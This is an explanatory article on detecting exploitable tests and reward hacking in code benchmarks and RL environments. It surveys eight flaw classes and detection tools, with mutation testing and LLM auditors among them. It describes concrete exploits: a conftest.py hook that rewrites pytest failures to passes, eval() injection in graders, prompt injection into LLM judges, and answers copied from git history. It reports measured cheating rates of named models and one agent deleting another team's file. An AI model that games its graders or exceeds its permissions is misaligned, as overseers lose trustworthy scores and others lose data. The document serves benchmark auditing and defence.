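# Automated detection of exploitable tests and reward hacking in code using language models

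## How tests grade code and how they can be gamed

Language models now write a great deal of software, and the people who train and compare these models need to grade it without reading all of it. They mostly do this by running tests, which are small programs that call the submitted code with chosen inputs and check the results. A test suite is the fixed set of tests that decides whether a submission passes. Tests are easy to run and repeat, but a submission can sometimes pass them without doing the task. A model that gets its score or reward this way is reward hacking. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports reward hacking in leading models even without overfitting to a benchmark. Automated detection uses fixed rules, language models and code execution to look for tasks that allow reward hacking and submissions that result from it.

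### From issue text to score

*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reprints the text of a task from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark (a standard set of tasks for comparing models) built from problems in real software projects. In this task, users of a program called Flipt cannot choose how much detail it logs about gRPC, a protocol for calls between programs. The task is to add a setting that Flipt reads from its configuration file and that defaults to "ERROR" when the file leaves it out.

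An agent is a language model that can run commands and edit files over many steps. It gets this text and a copy of the project's repository, which contains the source files and their history of changes. The agent edits some files and stops, and the difference between the edited files and the originals is its patch. The evaluation applies the patch inside a container, an isolated environment with the right software versions installed, and runs the tests there. Some of these tests fail on the original project and should pass once the issue is fixed, while others check that the patch hasn't broken behaviour that already worked. For Flipt, one test might load a configuration without the new key and check that the level is "ERROR". The test runner prints a log, a short script called a parser extracts each test's result, and the task counts as resolved if every required test passed.

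Evaluation code here means everything that turns a submission into a score: the tests, grading scripts, parser, container and container settings. Each task has a reference patch, the known correct solution, which many papers call the gold patch.

### The same signal as score and as reward

A benchmark averages the pass results over its tasks and publishes the figure. In reinforcement learning, where a model attempts tasks and the training algorithm makes rewarded behaviour more likely, the same pass result becomes the reward. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, describe a common arrangement. The model produces a group of responses to one task, the checker gives each response a reward r of 0 or 1, and an algorithm called GRPO computes an "advantage" for each:

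$$A = \frac{r - \mu}{\sigma + \epsilon}$$

Here μ is the average reward in the group, σ is the standard deviation of those rewards, and ε is a tiny constant to prevent division by zero. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose the model tries the Flipt task eight times and two attempts pass. One adds the setting properly, and the other checks for the test's configuration file and returns the expected value only for that file. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each passing attempt gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failing one about −0.58. The advantage depends only on the rewards, so training reinforces the attempt that games the test as strongly as the one that adds the setting properly.

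The harm weak tests do in training seems to vary a lot. Gupta and Joshi conclude that random grading errors mostly slow learning, while errors the model can learn to trigger may stall or wreck it. In a controlled experiment they report, a checker wrongly rewarded answers containing the word "python", and the share of problems the model solved on a single attempt ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a clean checker. But they also report a study of leaky unit tests for short programming problems in which the reward during training rose by 8.37 points and accuracy on held-out problems changed by only 0.20. Whether a model learns to exploit a weak test suite depends on how often it stumbles on the exploit during training and how much reward the exploit earns.

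### Weak tests and exposed evaluation code

An audit looks for two weaknesses, and they need different repairs.

Tests may check too little to reject a wrong solution. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, asked a language model to write wrong patches that would still pass. One patch, for the web framework Django, sets the variables for encrypted connections only when the file names are exactly those used in the test, so it does not work for users whose files have other names. The evaluation ran as designed, but the suite lacked a test with a different file name.

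The other weakness is evaluation code that the agent can influence. A patch runs in the same container as the tests, so it may be able to change the runner's settings or print lines that the parser reads as results. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) described models exploiting bugs in its scoring code and subverting the task setup, and Wang and colleagues have since sorted past incidents into eight recurring flaw patterns. Gupta and Joshi cite a training experiment in which a small model, Phi-4-mini, could overwrite its own evaluator. It ended with a hacking rate of 99.9% and solved 1.2% of problems on a single attempt. The fix is to isolate the evaluation so that the agent cannot write to anything that determines its score, because without isolation even a perfect set of tests can be bypassed.

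Leaked answers don't fit neatly into this division. If the container keeps the project's later history, that history includes the reference patch, and an agent can copy it. The copied code is correct, so no test can reject it. Only the trajectory, the full record of the agent's reasoning, commands and outputs, shows where the code came from.

Tests can also reject correct work. A Flipt test might require an internal function to have a particular name that the issue never mentions, so a sound fix that used another name would fail. Rajan cites an OpenAI audit of SWE-bench Verified, another benchmark of the same kind, which found that at least 59.4% of 138 hard tasks had tests that reject correct solutions.

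It is tempting to add all of this up as "broken tasks", but the total would be hard to interpret. Write ρ⁺ for the share of wrong solutions that a suite accepts and ρ⁻ for the share of correct solutions that it rejects. A wrong solution then earns an average reward of ρ⁺, a correct one earns 1 − ρ⁻, and the gap between them is

$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

A suite that accepts 20% of wrong solutions and rejects 10% of correct ones has J = 0.7, and so does a suite with the two rates swapped, but they are not equally bad to train on. Gupta and Joshi report experiments in which unit test results were flipped at random. At J = 0.3, models finished at 16.0 when most of the errors were wrong rejections and at 14.6 when most were wrong acceptances, compared with 20.8 with clean tests. The mechanism is clearest in extreme cases. If a suite rejects every attempt in a group, the rewards are all equal,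 so the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the task. If it accepts a trick, the model learns the trick. Tightening a suite to block wrong patches can also make it reject more correct ones, so a curator can't determine from an audit that pools the two errors whether to tighten or loosen the suite.

### A sorting function and three lists

Suppose the task is to write a function that sorts a list of numbers. The test suite calls it on [3, 1, 2], [5, 4] and [9, 7, 8] and compares the results with the right answers. A submission can pass all three tests by storing the sorted versions of these lists, returning the stored answer when it receives one of them, and returning any other list unchanged. This is an exploit, a submission or action that passes the evaluation without solving the task.

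A static check applies a rule to the text or structure of code without running it. One such check could search the submission for the inputs that appear in the test file. It would find all three lists and flag the submission. This rule takes almost no compute, but it is brittle. It would miss a submission that identified each list by its length and first element, because the lists would no longer appear in the text. It would also flag a legitimate sorting function that had [3, 1, 2] as an example in a comment. A different rule could inspect the test file alone, before anyone submits code, and flag any suite with only a handful of fixed inputs.

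A language model reading the submission could notice that the code never compares two numbers, so the function cannot sort a list that is not in its table. This would be true even if the table were disguised. Given only the tests, the model could also predict that a look-up table would pass them, and write one. The model's judgment is not proof, however, and it may be wrong on a patch of several hundred lines.

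Running a fourth test shows that the submission is wrong. On [2, 1], a correct function returns [1, 2], but the submission returns [2, 1]. This is a witness test, because the reference patch passes it, the suspect submission fails it, and the task plainly requires the behavior it checks. The input has to be chosen with care, since the look-up function gives the right answer on [1, 2, 3], which is already in order. A failure also doesn't show how the code came to be wrong. A real attempt at sorting with a bug in its handling of two-element lists would fail in the same way, so a person or a model still has to read the code to tell a bug from a trick.

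Real look-ups work much like this one but take more effort to write. Random inputs offer little protection against them if the seeds, the starting values that make the inputs repeatable, never change. Rajan found a patch that recognized a test's random number generator by its seeds and returned answers from a built-in table. The patch had passed its tests and gone into the training data of an open coding agent.

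### Auditing a task, auditing a solution

Before any agent runs on a task, an audit can check whether some wrong submission would pass. The audit uses the issue, the test suite, the rest of the evaluation code and usually the reference patch. The attacker is the language model that an auditor instructs to write wrong submissions that pass. A task is hackable if its evaluation accepts at least one confirmed exploit, and the hackability rate is the share of tasks found hackable by a named attacker under stated conditions. The definition has to include the attacker because the rate more than doubled when Rajan used a stronger model on the same tasks.

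An audit can also check whether a particular solution that passed is wrong or was obtained dishonestly. The result can differ from the result for the task. The three-list sorting task is hackable, yet most of the functions that pass it may sort correctly. And a task that withstood every attack in an audit can still let through a trick that the attacker never thought of. Curators can check tasks first, to repair or drop them before spending money on training, and check solutions afterwards to correct a leaderboard or clean training data.

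Precision and recall measure how good the flags are in either kind of audit. Suppose four of a benchmark's ten tasks are hackable, and an audit flags five tasks, three of them correctly. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, here 3 of 5, or 60%. Recall is the share of real flaws that the audit flags, here 3 of 4, or 75%. Either is easy to raise at the other's expense. An audit that flags all ten tasks has 100% recall but 40% precision, while one that flags a single blatant case has 100% precision but 25% recall. A false alarm wastes an engineer's time, or removes a good task if the curator deletes it, and a miss leaves the exploit in place.

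Recall is much harder to measure than precision. An auditor can estimate precision by checking the flagged tasks, but measuring recall requires knowing the total number of flaws, which nobody knows for a real benchmark. The auditor can instead plant known flaws and count how many the audit finds, or compare the audit's findings with those of a more thorough search, though that search will also miss some flaws.

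### How often current models cheat

Many models exploit tests that can be gamed. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the security company Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker in December 2026, with a reward-hacking test that covers 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. Fakti.bg reported rates ranging from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 4.1% and xAI's Grok 4.7 at 50.9%. Gray Swan also counts behavior other than gaming tests. For example, one agent that had to free space in a shared store deleted a large file another team was still using.

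CheatBench, from September 2026, covers ten categories of work, most of them outside programming. Nearly all pair an assignment that implies honest work with a planted chance to cheat, such as a log that gives away where the answer file is. The software engineering category uses twenty SWE-bench Pro tasks and leaves the existing fixes within reach, in the repository's history or on the web. An LLM judge, a language model asked for a verdict, counts a task against the agent if it deliberately went looking for the fix. Three models appear in both sets of results:

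| Model | Gray Swan | CheatBench, all categories | CheatBench, software engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% | 11.2% | 0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 77.9% | 15% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 75% | 5% |

A model's overall cheating rate is a poor guide to how often it cheats on coding tasks. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in every episode of several other categories but on only 5% of the software tasks, while DeepSeek V4 Pro, with a similar overall rate, looked for the existing fix on 68% of them. Phan and colleagues also point out that a low score shows only that the agent did not take the opportunities to cheat that they had planted.

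These figures measure a model's tendency to cheat when it has the chance, not how weak any test is. Adding "Don't cheat!" to the prompt cut GPT-6 Astra's overall CheatBench score from 47.4% to 2.8%, even though the tasks and their graders were unchanged. The same change cut Gemini 3.8 Flash's score only from 74.9% to 58.9%. Likewise, the three-list sorting suite would remain just as easy to fool if a model solved it honestly, and the next model trained on it might cheat.

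## Flaws in evaluation code and the static checks that find them

Some weaknesses affect only a single test, but those that make a whole benchmark exploitable are usually in the evaluation code around the tests. Wang and colleagues label their eight classes of such flaws V1 to V8. They also built BenchJack, a system in which a coding agent audits a benchmark for them with the help of static checks, and ran it on ten agent benchmarks. Their motivating example was a flaw in SWE-bench that nine lines of code can exploit.

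### The configuration file that survives the reset

SWE-bench's evaluation restores every file that the task's official test patch touches, so an agent gains nothing by deleting or weakening the tests in those files. It leaves all other files as they are, including any new ones the agent created.

The exploit also depends on pytest, the program that runs the tests in many Python projects. When pytest starts, it automatically loads configuration files named conftest.py. Developers use these files for routine tasks, such as setting up a database that many tests share. A conftest.py file can also register hooks, which are functions that pytest calls at fixed points during a run. A hook called just after a test finishes can edit pytest's report of the outcome before pytest prints it.

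The agent does not fix the bug and submits a patch that only adds a conftest.py, containing a pytest hook, at the top of the repository. The evaluation applies the patch and resets the test files, which the agent never changed. Pytest loads the new file and runs the real tests on the unfixed code. The tests that check for the fix fail, but the hook changes each outcome to "passed" and removes the error message. Pytest then prints a log full of passes, and the parser marks the task as resolved. Wang and colleagues submitted this exploit for all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and report that the official pipeline marked every one as resolved.

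This is hard to catch with a rule because the fault lies in what the reset leaves out, and no line of the evaluation code looks wrong. A rule can instead match a test runner that starts inside a container the agent controls, which is a broader warning sign. BenchJack's instructions to its coding agent include this sign.

A narrower rule could reject any patch that contains a conftest.py, but it would block legitimate fixes that need to change that file and would not protect projects in other languages. SWE-bench Pro kept its parser in the same container as the agent's patch, and BenchJack's exploit replaced the parser. It used a conftest.py to do this in Python projects, and in Go projects it added a test package with a start-up function that runs automatically.

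Wang and colleagues use the SWE-bench case as their example of isolation failure (V1), but their results table lists it under trusting untrusted output (V7). Both labels fit, since the agent's file runs alongside the tests and the grader accepts the resulting log. The classes overlap a good deal, so counts by class are approximate.

### Shared containers, spare permissions and exposed answers

In an isolation failure (V1), the agent and the evaluation code share an environment. Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, copies its tests into the container only after the agent has finished, which stops the agent from reading or editing them. But the test script then uses curl, a standard download program, to fetch the software that runs the tests. The agent had administrator rights in the container, so BenchJack's exploit replaced curl with a program that delivered a fake test runner,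 and the unmodified tests never ran.

A static check can search for a test command that runs in the agent's container, or for a folder that both the agent and the grader can write to. A rule can match either one when it appears in a single file, but is less reliable when a separate system chooses the container at run time. For example, FrontierSWE, a set of 17 programming tasks that each allow about 20 hours of work, runs the agent and then the grader in the same sandbox. A rule that reads only the grading script would miss this, because the software that launches both determines where they run.

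Excessive permissions (V8) are much easier to match because they usually appear as explicit settings. The AgentBench component that grades answers to database questions runs as root (the administrator account) and can access the host machine's Docker socket, through which programs start and control containers. Comparing answers requires neither. A rule can flag the line that connects the socket, or a Dockerfile (the instructions for building a container) that never switches to an ordinary user.

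A rule that flags a permission can't determine whether the task needs it. For example, an agent may need internet access to install packages, but could also use it to look up the answer. NIST, the US standards agency, describes internet access as a common cause of "solution contamination", in which an agent solves a task with information it wouldn't have in the realistic setting. Wang and colleagues say that excessive permissions rarely break a benchmark alone, and they rate each one by what it would let an agent do when combined with other flaws.

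When a benchmark includes the answers with the test (V2), the agent can copy them. NetArena, a benchmark about managing computer networks, published all 5,000 question-and-answer pairs for one of its applications in its public code repository. Such leaks are easy to find by searching for fields named "answer", "expected" or "gold", or for public download addresses.

But an agent can sometimes obtain answers that aren't stored under such a name. MLE-bench, which is made up of Kaggle machine learning competitions, kept its private test labels in a protected folder. However, the script that prepared each of the targeted competitions split a public dataset into training and test parts with a fixed random seed, so an agent with internet access could download the dataset, rerun the split and recover the labels. BenchJack's exploit did this for 74 of 75 competitions. To find the leak by reading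 the code, an auditor has to connect the fixed seed, the public data source and the open network, each of which is unremarkable alone.

A search for field names also fails on a project's version history, which git stores in compressed form. Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* describes a training run in which the company's agent's score on SWE-Bench Pro jumped by 20% over a weekend to about 64%, enough for first place on the leaderboard. The task images still contained the full history, and the agent had been retrieving the reference solutions from it. Poolside grew suspicious because other benchmarks showed no such jump. A more direct check would list the commits (saved versions) in every task image and flag any that come after the task's starting point. This takes a few lines of script and no language model, but it would miss copies of the history on the web.

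### How a rule gets from source text to a finding

In remote code execution into the evaluator (V3), the grader runs text from the agent as a program. Static checks work best on this class, and AgentBench shows how they work.

In AgentBench's database tasks, the agent submits its final answer through a tool call. The answer should be a list of strings, but the grader doesn't enforce this. If the grader receives a single string that starts and ends with square brackets, it passes the string to `eval()`, a Python function that runs text as code, presumably to turn text like "[1, 2]" into a list. But an agent can put any instructions between the brackets. BenchJack's exploit used them to replace the answer-comparison function with one that always reports a match, and all 300 tasks in that part of the benchmark passed.

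In simplified form, the grader does this:

```python
answer = list(arguments.values())[0]
if answer.startswith("[") and answer.endswith("]"):
    answer = eval(answer)
```

Now compare an invented grader that reads the names of the required tests from the benchmark's own dataset, where they are stored as text:

```python
row = dataset[task_id]
required_tests = eval(row["required_tests"])
```

The agent can't write to this dataset, so it can't cheat by using the call to run code. A careful maintainer would still replace the call in case somebody tampers with the dataset.

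The crudest rule searches the source text for the characters `eval(`. It finds both calls, but it also matches those characters in comments and in `literal_eval(`, a safe function that accepts only plain values such as numbers, strings and lists. When Wang and colleagues had a coding agent repair AgentBench, the agent replaced `eval()` with a safe parser of this kind, so a text search would probably still flag the grader after the fix.

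A better rule works on a syntax tree, which a parser builds from the source text. The tree represents the program's structure as nodes for function calls, assignments, variable names and so on. The line `answer = eval(answer)` becomes an assignment node whose right-hand side is a call node, containing the function name `eval` and the argument `answer`. Semgrep, a widely used scanning tool, compares patterns with these trees. A pattern for "any call to `eval`" matches however the programmer spaced the line or named the variable. It doesn't match comments, which aren't in the tree, or `literal_eval`, which is a different name, but it still matches the harmless call on the dataset.

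To distinguish the two calls, the rule has to account for where the data came from. Whoever writes the rule lists the sources, where agent-controlled data enters the program, and the sinks, which are operations that are dangerous to perform on such data. The tool marks all data from a source as tainted and follows it through assignments and function calls. In AgentBench, `arguments` is a source because it holds the agent's tool call. The first line copies a value from it into `answer`, which becomes tainted, and the third line passes `answer` to `eval()`, which is a sink, so the tool reports a finding. In the invented grader, the dataset isn't listed as a source, so no tainted data reaches the sink and the tool reports nothing.

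This removes the false alarm, but the rule now depends on a complete list of sources. OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, has a source that such a list could miss. To check whether an agent had pinned the right applications, its grader ran a command inside the agent's virtual machine (a simulated computer) and passed the output to `eval()` on the grading machine. An agent can change the setting that this command prints, but the tool can't trace that influence because it passes through the virtual machine's settings, outside the grader's code. The rule works only if its author counted everything from the virtual machine as agent-controlled.

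Some benchmarks have to run the agent's code, so finding a call that executes it is weak evidence of a flaw. NetArena asks for Python programs and compares their results with the correct ones, so its evaluation code has to execute what the agent wrote. Its mistake was to run the programs in the same process as the comparison, with a filter that removed lines starting with "import". The filter was easy to avoid because Python has other ways to load a module. A tool that treated the filter as a valid safeguard would have reported the benchmark as safe.

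### Results and judge prompts that the agent can write

An agent can decide its own score even if the grader runs nothing from it, a flaw called trusting untrusted output (V7). In FrontierSWE, the last step of grading writes the reward to a file, which an outer program reads to record the score. The agent works in the same sandbox beforehand and can write to the same folder. If the agent leaves a file there with a perfect reward, and the test script then stops early because of an error, nothing overwrites the file and the outer program records a perfect score.

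A rule can look for code that reads rewards or test reports from a folder the agent can write to. This again requires matching the path the grader reads with the permissions on that path, and the two are often in different files. The untrusted output also may not be a file. SWE-bench Verified's grader counts a test as passed when a line of the log begins with "PASSED" and the test's name. This code is ordinary text processing, and it is exploitable only because programs the agent controls can print to the same log.

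Prompt injection into an LLM judge (V4) has the same structure, except that the agent's text ends up in a prompt. For some tasks, WebArena, a web navigation benchmark, uses a language model to check whether the agent's final answer is correct. It pastes the answer into the judge's prompt without marking where it begins or ends, so an agent could write an "answer" that reads like grading instructions and tells the judge to mark it correct.

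A static rule for prompt injection would match code that inserts a variable into a judge's prompt without separators. Nearly every benchmark with an LLM judge contains code that resembles this, because the judge has to receive the answer somehow. A match is also weak evidence that an injection would work, since that depends on how the judge model responds. A benchmark that adds separators would pass the check, but its judge may still follow instructions placed between them. BenchJack's full exploit for WebArena doesn't settle how serious the problem is, because it replaced the judge's replies directly and didn't have to persuade a real judge.

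### Scoring that accepts too much

Weak string matching (V5) and evaluation logic gaps (V6) concern the scoring itself, and they would remain even if the agent were perfectly isolated.

WebArena is also an example of weak matching. Many of its tasks count an answer as correct if it contains the reference answer, ignoring case. An agent can therefore pass a task whose reference answer is "7" or "yes" by submitting one answer that lists every whole number from 0 to 999, followed by "yes" and "no". String matching is the only check for 335 of the 812 tasks.

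The obvious pattern to search for is Python's `in` operator, which tests whether one piece of text contains another. The operator is so common in ordinary code that this rule raises many false alarms. The rule also can't show whether containment is too weak a test, because that depends on the reference answers, which are in the data files and not in the scoring function. Containment is reasonable when the answer is a full street address but poor when it is a single digit. An auditor would probably learn more from a short script that lists all the one-word reference answers than from the code rule.

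Logic gaps are paths through the scoring code that give credit without checking the work. MLE-bench wraps each competition's scoring function in a handler that catches any error and returns no score. Later code doesn't treat a missing score as a failure, so a submission with the right columns but values that crash the metric avoids the failure path. A rule can find this flaw because a handler that catches every error and returns a default value has a recognizable shape in the syntax tree.

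Terminal-Bench had a flaw with no such recognizable pattern. Its code used Python's built-in `all()` to mark a task as resolved if every parsed test result was a pass. This is a natural way to write the check, and it is correct whenever there are results. But `all()` also returns true for an empty list, because the list contains no failures, so a task passed if its tests crashed before printing anything. A rule that flags every use of `all()` would mostly flag correct code.

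FieldWorkArena, a benchmark of workplace tasks, had a validation function that awarded full marks if the last message came from the agent, regardless of its content. A person reading the function sees the mistake quickly, but a static rule would need to encode which variable holds the answer and that the grader should check it.

### The toolbox and its limits

BenchJack gives its coding agent five static tools. Semgrep runs more than 30 rules that Wang and colleagues wrote for benchmarks. Bandit and Hadolint are existing linters, programs that flag risky or careless code. BenchJack's own two scripts are an analyzer for container settings and a "trust mapper" that uses syntax trees to show where agent-controlled data reaches evaluation code.

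| Tool | What it examines | Classes covered |
|---|---|---|
| Semgrep with custom rules | Source code, for patterns specific to benchmarks | V1 to V8 |
| Bandit | Python code, mainly calls that run text or start other programs | V3 |
| Dockerfile analyzer | Dockerfiles, related container settings and shell scripts | V1, V2, V8 |
| Trust mapper | Syntax trees, for file reads and writes and the boundary between agent and evaluator | V1, V3, V7 |
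| Hadolint | Dockerfiles, for departures from good practice | V8 |

Three tools apply to each of isolation, code execution and permissions, but only Semgrep applies to judge prompts (V4), string matching (V5) and scoring logic (V6). According to BenchJack's instructions, Semgrep's rules for V4 and V5 are especially prone to false positives. Wang and colleagues add that prewritten rules work poorly for logic errors, such as those in V4 and V6. The rules for judge prompts may therefore raise too many alarms and still miss real problems. "V1 to V8" in the table means only that at least one rule exists for each class.

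The instructions also tell the agent to treat each match as a lead and read the surrounding code. They warn that the scan is certain to miss some flaws, so an auditor shouldn't take a clean scan as evidence that a benchmark is sound.

Static checks are still useful because they give the same result each time and take very little compute to repeat, so a maintainer can run them whenever the evaluation code changes. The security company Trail of Bits publishes *semgrep-rules*, a collection of rules from its own audits that is meant for fast automatic checks of this sort. *benchprobe*, a small open-source tool, checks a benchmark's code for eight families of exploit. Its core path uses no language model or network connection. If the tool finds at least one vulnerability, it ends with an error code, which a build system can use to stop a release.

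Rules also perform the same way on unfamiliar code. The documentation for *benchmrk*, a tool for measuring security scanners, warns that a scanner based on a language model can do well on a well-known practice application but miss the same flaw in a company's private code, because it learned about the application rather than the pattern. A Semgrep rule matches the same pattern in both. This difference matters for checking benchmarks and training environments, because language models have very likely been trained on discussions of SWE-bench's flaws but can't have been trained on an environment that a laboratory built last week.

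### How the 219 flaws divide

BenchJack reported 219 distinct flaws across the ten benchmarks. Its coding agent found them by reading the code with access to the five tools. Wang and colleagues don't say how many the tools would have found alone, so the total doesn't measure how well static rules work. The scan labels every flaw as detected but not yet verified, so the total isn't a count of working exploits either.

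Most of the findings fall into four classes: answers shipped with the test (V2), code execution (V3), logic gaps (V6) and trusting untrusted output (V7). BenchJack grades each finding as critical, high, medium or low. Code execution is the most severe class. Judge prompts (V4) and weak string matching (V5) are among the mildest, partly because their effect depends heavily on the task and the judge.

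Most findings affect either a single task or every task in the benchmark, so raw counts of findings are misleading. BenchJack found relatively few isolation failures, but each tends to expose every task to the same exploit. Code execution flaws and logic gaps are more numerous, but an agent usually has to work out how to exploit them case by case. A single shared container could therefore make a benchmark's score meaningless, even if dozens of individually faulty tasks would leave the average nearly accurate.

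This is clearer from the flaws that made BenchJack's best exploits possible than from the totals. Wang and colleagues' table lists the main flaw or flaws in each of the ten benchmarks. Isolation failure and trusting untrusted output each appear for four benchmarks, shipped answers and code execution for two each, and weak string matching and logic gaps for one each. Judge prompts and excessive permissions don't appear.

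Rating each flaw separately can also understate the danger of combinations. WebArena stored its reference answers in configuration files on the same machine as the agent's browser, and the browser could open local files. BenchJack's exploit opened the file for each task and copied the answer. In AgentBench, an agent that can only submit answers cannot use the Docker socket on its own, but by also exploiting the `eval()` call, it could take control of the machine that hosts the benchmark.

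These findings describe the benchmarks as they were in the spring of 2026. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) had already reported in April that an exploit agent from Berkeley scored 100% on six of eight benchmarks without solving a task. Maintainers have since revised several of the benchmarks, and Rajan notes that the second version of SWE-bench Pro repaired or retired 480 of the original 731 tasks. The classes of flaws are likely to outlast the particular bugs, though Wang and colleagues acknowledge that new kinds of evaluation may need new classes.

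### A checklist for people who build benchmarks

Wang and colleagues turned the eight classes into the Agent-Eval Checklist, 30 yes-or-no questions for designers to answer before they release a benchmark. The questions fall into seven groups:

- Isolation (6 questions), such as whether the evaluation code runs outside the agent's container and whether test files are read-only.
- Input handling (4), such as whether the grader avoids running agent text as code and checks that each answer has the expected format.
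- LLM judges (5), such as whether the prompt marks off the agent's text and whether fixed rules back up the judge's score where possible.
- Scoring (5), such as whether short answers require a close match and whether crashed tasks still count in the average.
- Evaluation logic (3), such as whether the grader actually calls the validation functions that it imports.
- Permissions (5), such as whether the agent can reach only the internet hosts that its task requires.
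- Adversarial testing (2), which asks for a hostile review of the scoring code and an attack on the full pipeline.

Some of these questions are already close to being static rules. A syntax tree shows whether a program imports a function and never calls it, and a search of the container settings shows whether the agent runs as root. Other questions need judgment, such as the one a reviewer asks of each input to the scorer in the hostile review, "what if the agent controlled this?" That question would have exposed the log in SWE-bench, the reward file in FrontierSWE and the output of the system command in OSWorld. Someone must also answer it before running a tracing tool, because the answers make up the tool's list of sources.

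The checklist takes more work than a scan because a person has to go through all 30 questions again for every new benchmark and revision, which is why Wang and colleagues automated the process. It is also easy to answer "yes" in good faith and be wrong. The designers of SWE-bench, for example, could truthfully have said that they restored the test files before running them.

### Running the grader on answers known to be wrong

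To answer one question in the evaluation logic group, the designer has to run an agent that gives an empty response on every task. Any task where it scores above zero has a logic gap. In a benchmark like SWE-bench, the empty response is an empty patch, which should never pass because some of the required tests fail on the original project by design. If one does pass, then the tests don't check for the fix, or the parser misread the log, or the task's list of required tests is empty. (SWE-bench Verified's grader used to count a task with no required tests as resolved.) The experiment doesn't show which of these happened, but it takes one run per task and needs no language model.

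Testing a grader with a submission that gives up is nearly as easy and catches other mistakes. OSWorld includes some deliberately impossible tasks, and it awarded full marks on them if the agent's last action was to declare failure. An agent that immediately declared failure on every task would have passed 30 of them without looking at the screen. The grader can't distinguish an agent that investigated from one that never started, although the answers aren't quite wrong, since the tasks are impossible.

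To expose Terminal-Bench's `all()` mistake, an auditor would have to give the grader an empty log. An idle agent wouldn't expose it, because the tests would run normally and fail, so the list of results wouldn't be empty. It therefore makes sense to feed bad inputs to the parser and the scoring function separately, as well as to the whole pipeline.

Rajan took this further with grader mutation, which damages a correct answer. He applied it to Terminal-Bench-Science, where agents produce scientific results such as fitted parameters or reconstructed maps. For each task, a script corrupted the reference solution's output by multiplying values by a constant, adding noise, shuffling rows, filling columns with one value, cutting off the end of a file, or replacing numbers with infinity or NaN ("not a number", the marker for an undefined result). The script then ran every corrupted version through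 the task's real grader, without using a language model.

A script produced 780 corrupted outputs for 40 tasks. In 35 tasks, the grader accepted no output that was clearly wrong beyond its stated precision. Four graders accepted outputs that the script had scaled or corrupted beyond that precision. The remaining grader accepted a useless output. Its task asked for tables that included the locations of optimum points, but the grader checked only the number of rows and the minimum value in each table, so an output with every location replaced by NaN still earned full reward.

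A text rule would have been unlikely to find this, because the grader's existing checks are correct and the mistake is that it never reads the locations. To notice this in the code, an auditor has to compare what the task asked for with what the grader reads. Mutation can reveal the omission without that comparison. It damages each part of the answer in turn, and if the score doesn't change, the grader isn't checking that part.

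A grader's source code may show that it tolerates an error of 10%, but not whether 10% is too generous for the problem. Running the grader on scaled outputs at least shows how far off an answer can be before it is rejected. NaN is also a useful test input because any greater-than or less-than comparison with it is false. A grader that rejects an answer "if the error is greater than the limit" will therefore accept NaN, while one that accepts an answer "if the error is less than the limit" will reject it. The two versions look equivalent in the source code and agree on almost every ordinary number.

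Mutation still requires judgment about what counts as wrong. One of the five loose graders, which checks a map of magnetic susceptibility, accepted the reference map with every value multiplied by 1.34. Standard methods for this problem tend to underestimate the true values, so the grader has to allow some error of scale, and Rajan left specialists to decide how much.

Language models instructed to attack the same benchmark found none of the five flaws. Rajan's single-attempt attacks failed on all five, and a more persistent agent, with up to an hour per task, scored zero on the four tasks it finished. He suggests that attackers look for shortcuts to a passing answer, whereas mutation tests tolerances and unread fields. In most cases, a loose tolerance would help only an attacker that already had something close to the right answer. This explains the unread locations less well, though an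 attacker that hadn't seen the grader had no particular reason to try leaving them undefined.

Mutation also misses some flaws because it changes the content of an answer but not the evaluation environment. Scaling or shuffling an answer, for example, would not have revealed that SWE-bench loads an agent's conftest.py. Mutation works best when the answer is a table or an array that a script can corrupt mechanically. A script cannot easily do this to a patch for a large program, so finding a wrong patch that still passes requires something that can read the code.

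## Language models that read evaluation code and write exploits

A language model can compare what a task requires with what its grader reads, which a pattern-matching rule cannot do. The simplest method is to have the model read the evaluation code and report flaws. The model can also write a submission that exploits a flaw, and an auditor can run it to see whether it passes. Reading the code can reveal many kinds of defect, but a working exploit is harder to dismiss as a false alarm.

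### Following the agent's data into the grader

BenchJack reads a benchmark's evaluation code and writes exploits for it. Its auditor, a coding agent, begins by finding the command that starts an official evaluation, the functions that score a submission, the files that hold the tasks and answers, and any calls to an LLM judge. It then lists where data controlled by the tested agent enters the evaluation code. The auditor must also collect every task's identifier with a script instead of typing them out, so that later findings refer to tasks that exist.

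Next, the auditor receives a summary of the map and goes through the eight flaw classes one at a time. For each class, it must answer "present", "absent" or "uncertain" and cite the supporting file and line. It records every flaw in a ledger with the affected task, the class, a severity and a short explanation. A flaw in shared code gets a single entry that covers all tasks.

A maintainer can check a finding in minutes when it cites a file and line number, though the cited line may turn out to be harmless. Wang and colleagues also offer the procedure as a "skill", a single file of instructions that an ordinary coding agent follows in one session. They warn that this lighter version can still hallucinate flaws because it lacks the full system's retries and second-round checks. They used the full system for all their published figures.

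### Comparing the parts of a task

A grader can be free of security flaws and still measure the wrong thing. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a task from ScienceAgentBench, a benchmark of scientific data analysis. The task's instructions name a heart recording sampled at 1,000 Hz, but the reference solution loads a different file, sampled at 100 Hz. Another task asks for a list of drugs as SMILES strings (text codes for chemical structures), but its evaluation script searches the list for drug names. Each file looks reasonable on its own, and both tasks had passed several rounds of human review.

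BenchGuard looks for such mismatches. It gives a language model the task's instructions, reference solution, evaluation script and environment settings together. In one call, the model works out what the task requires, checks the reference solution and then the script against those requirements, looks for gaps in the instructions and problems in the environment, and merges duplicate findings. Two findings count as duplicates if a single fix would resolve both. BenchGuard also runs some static checks alongside the model.

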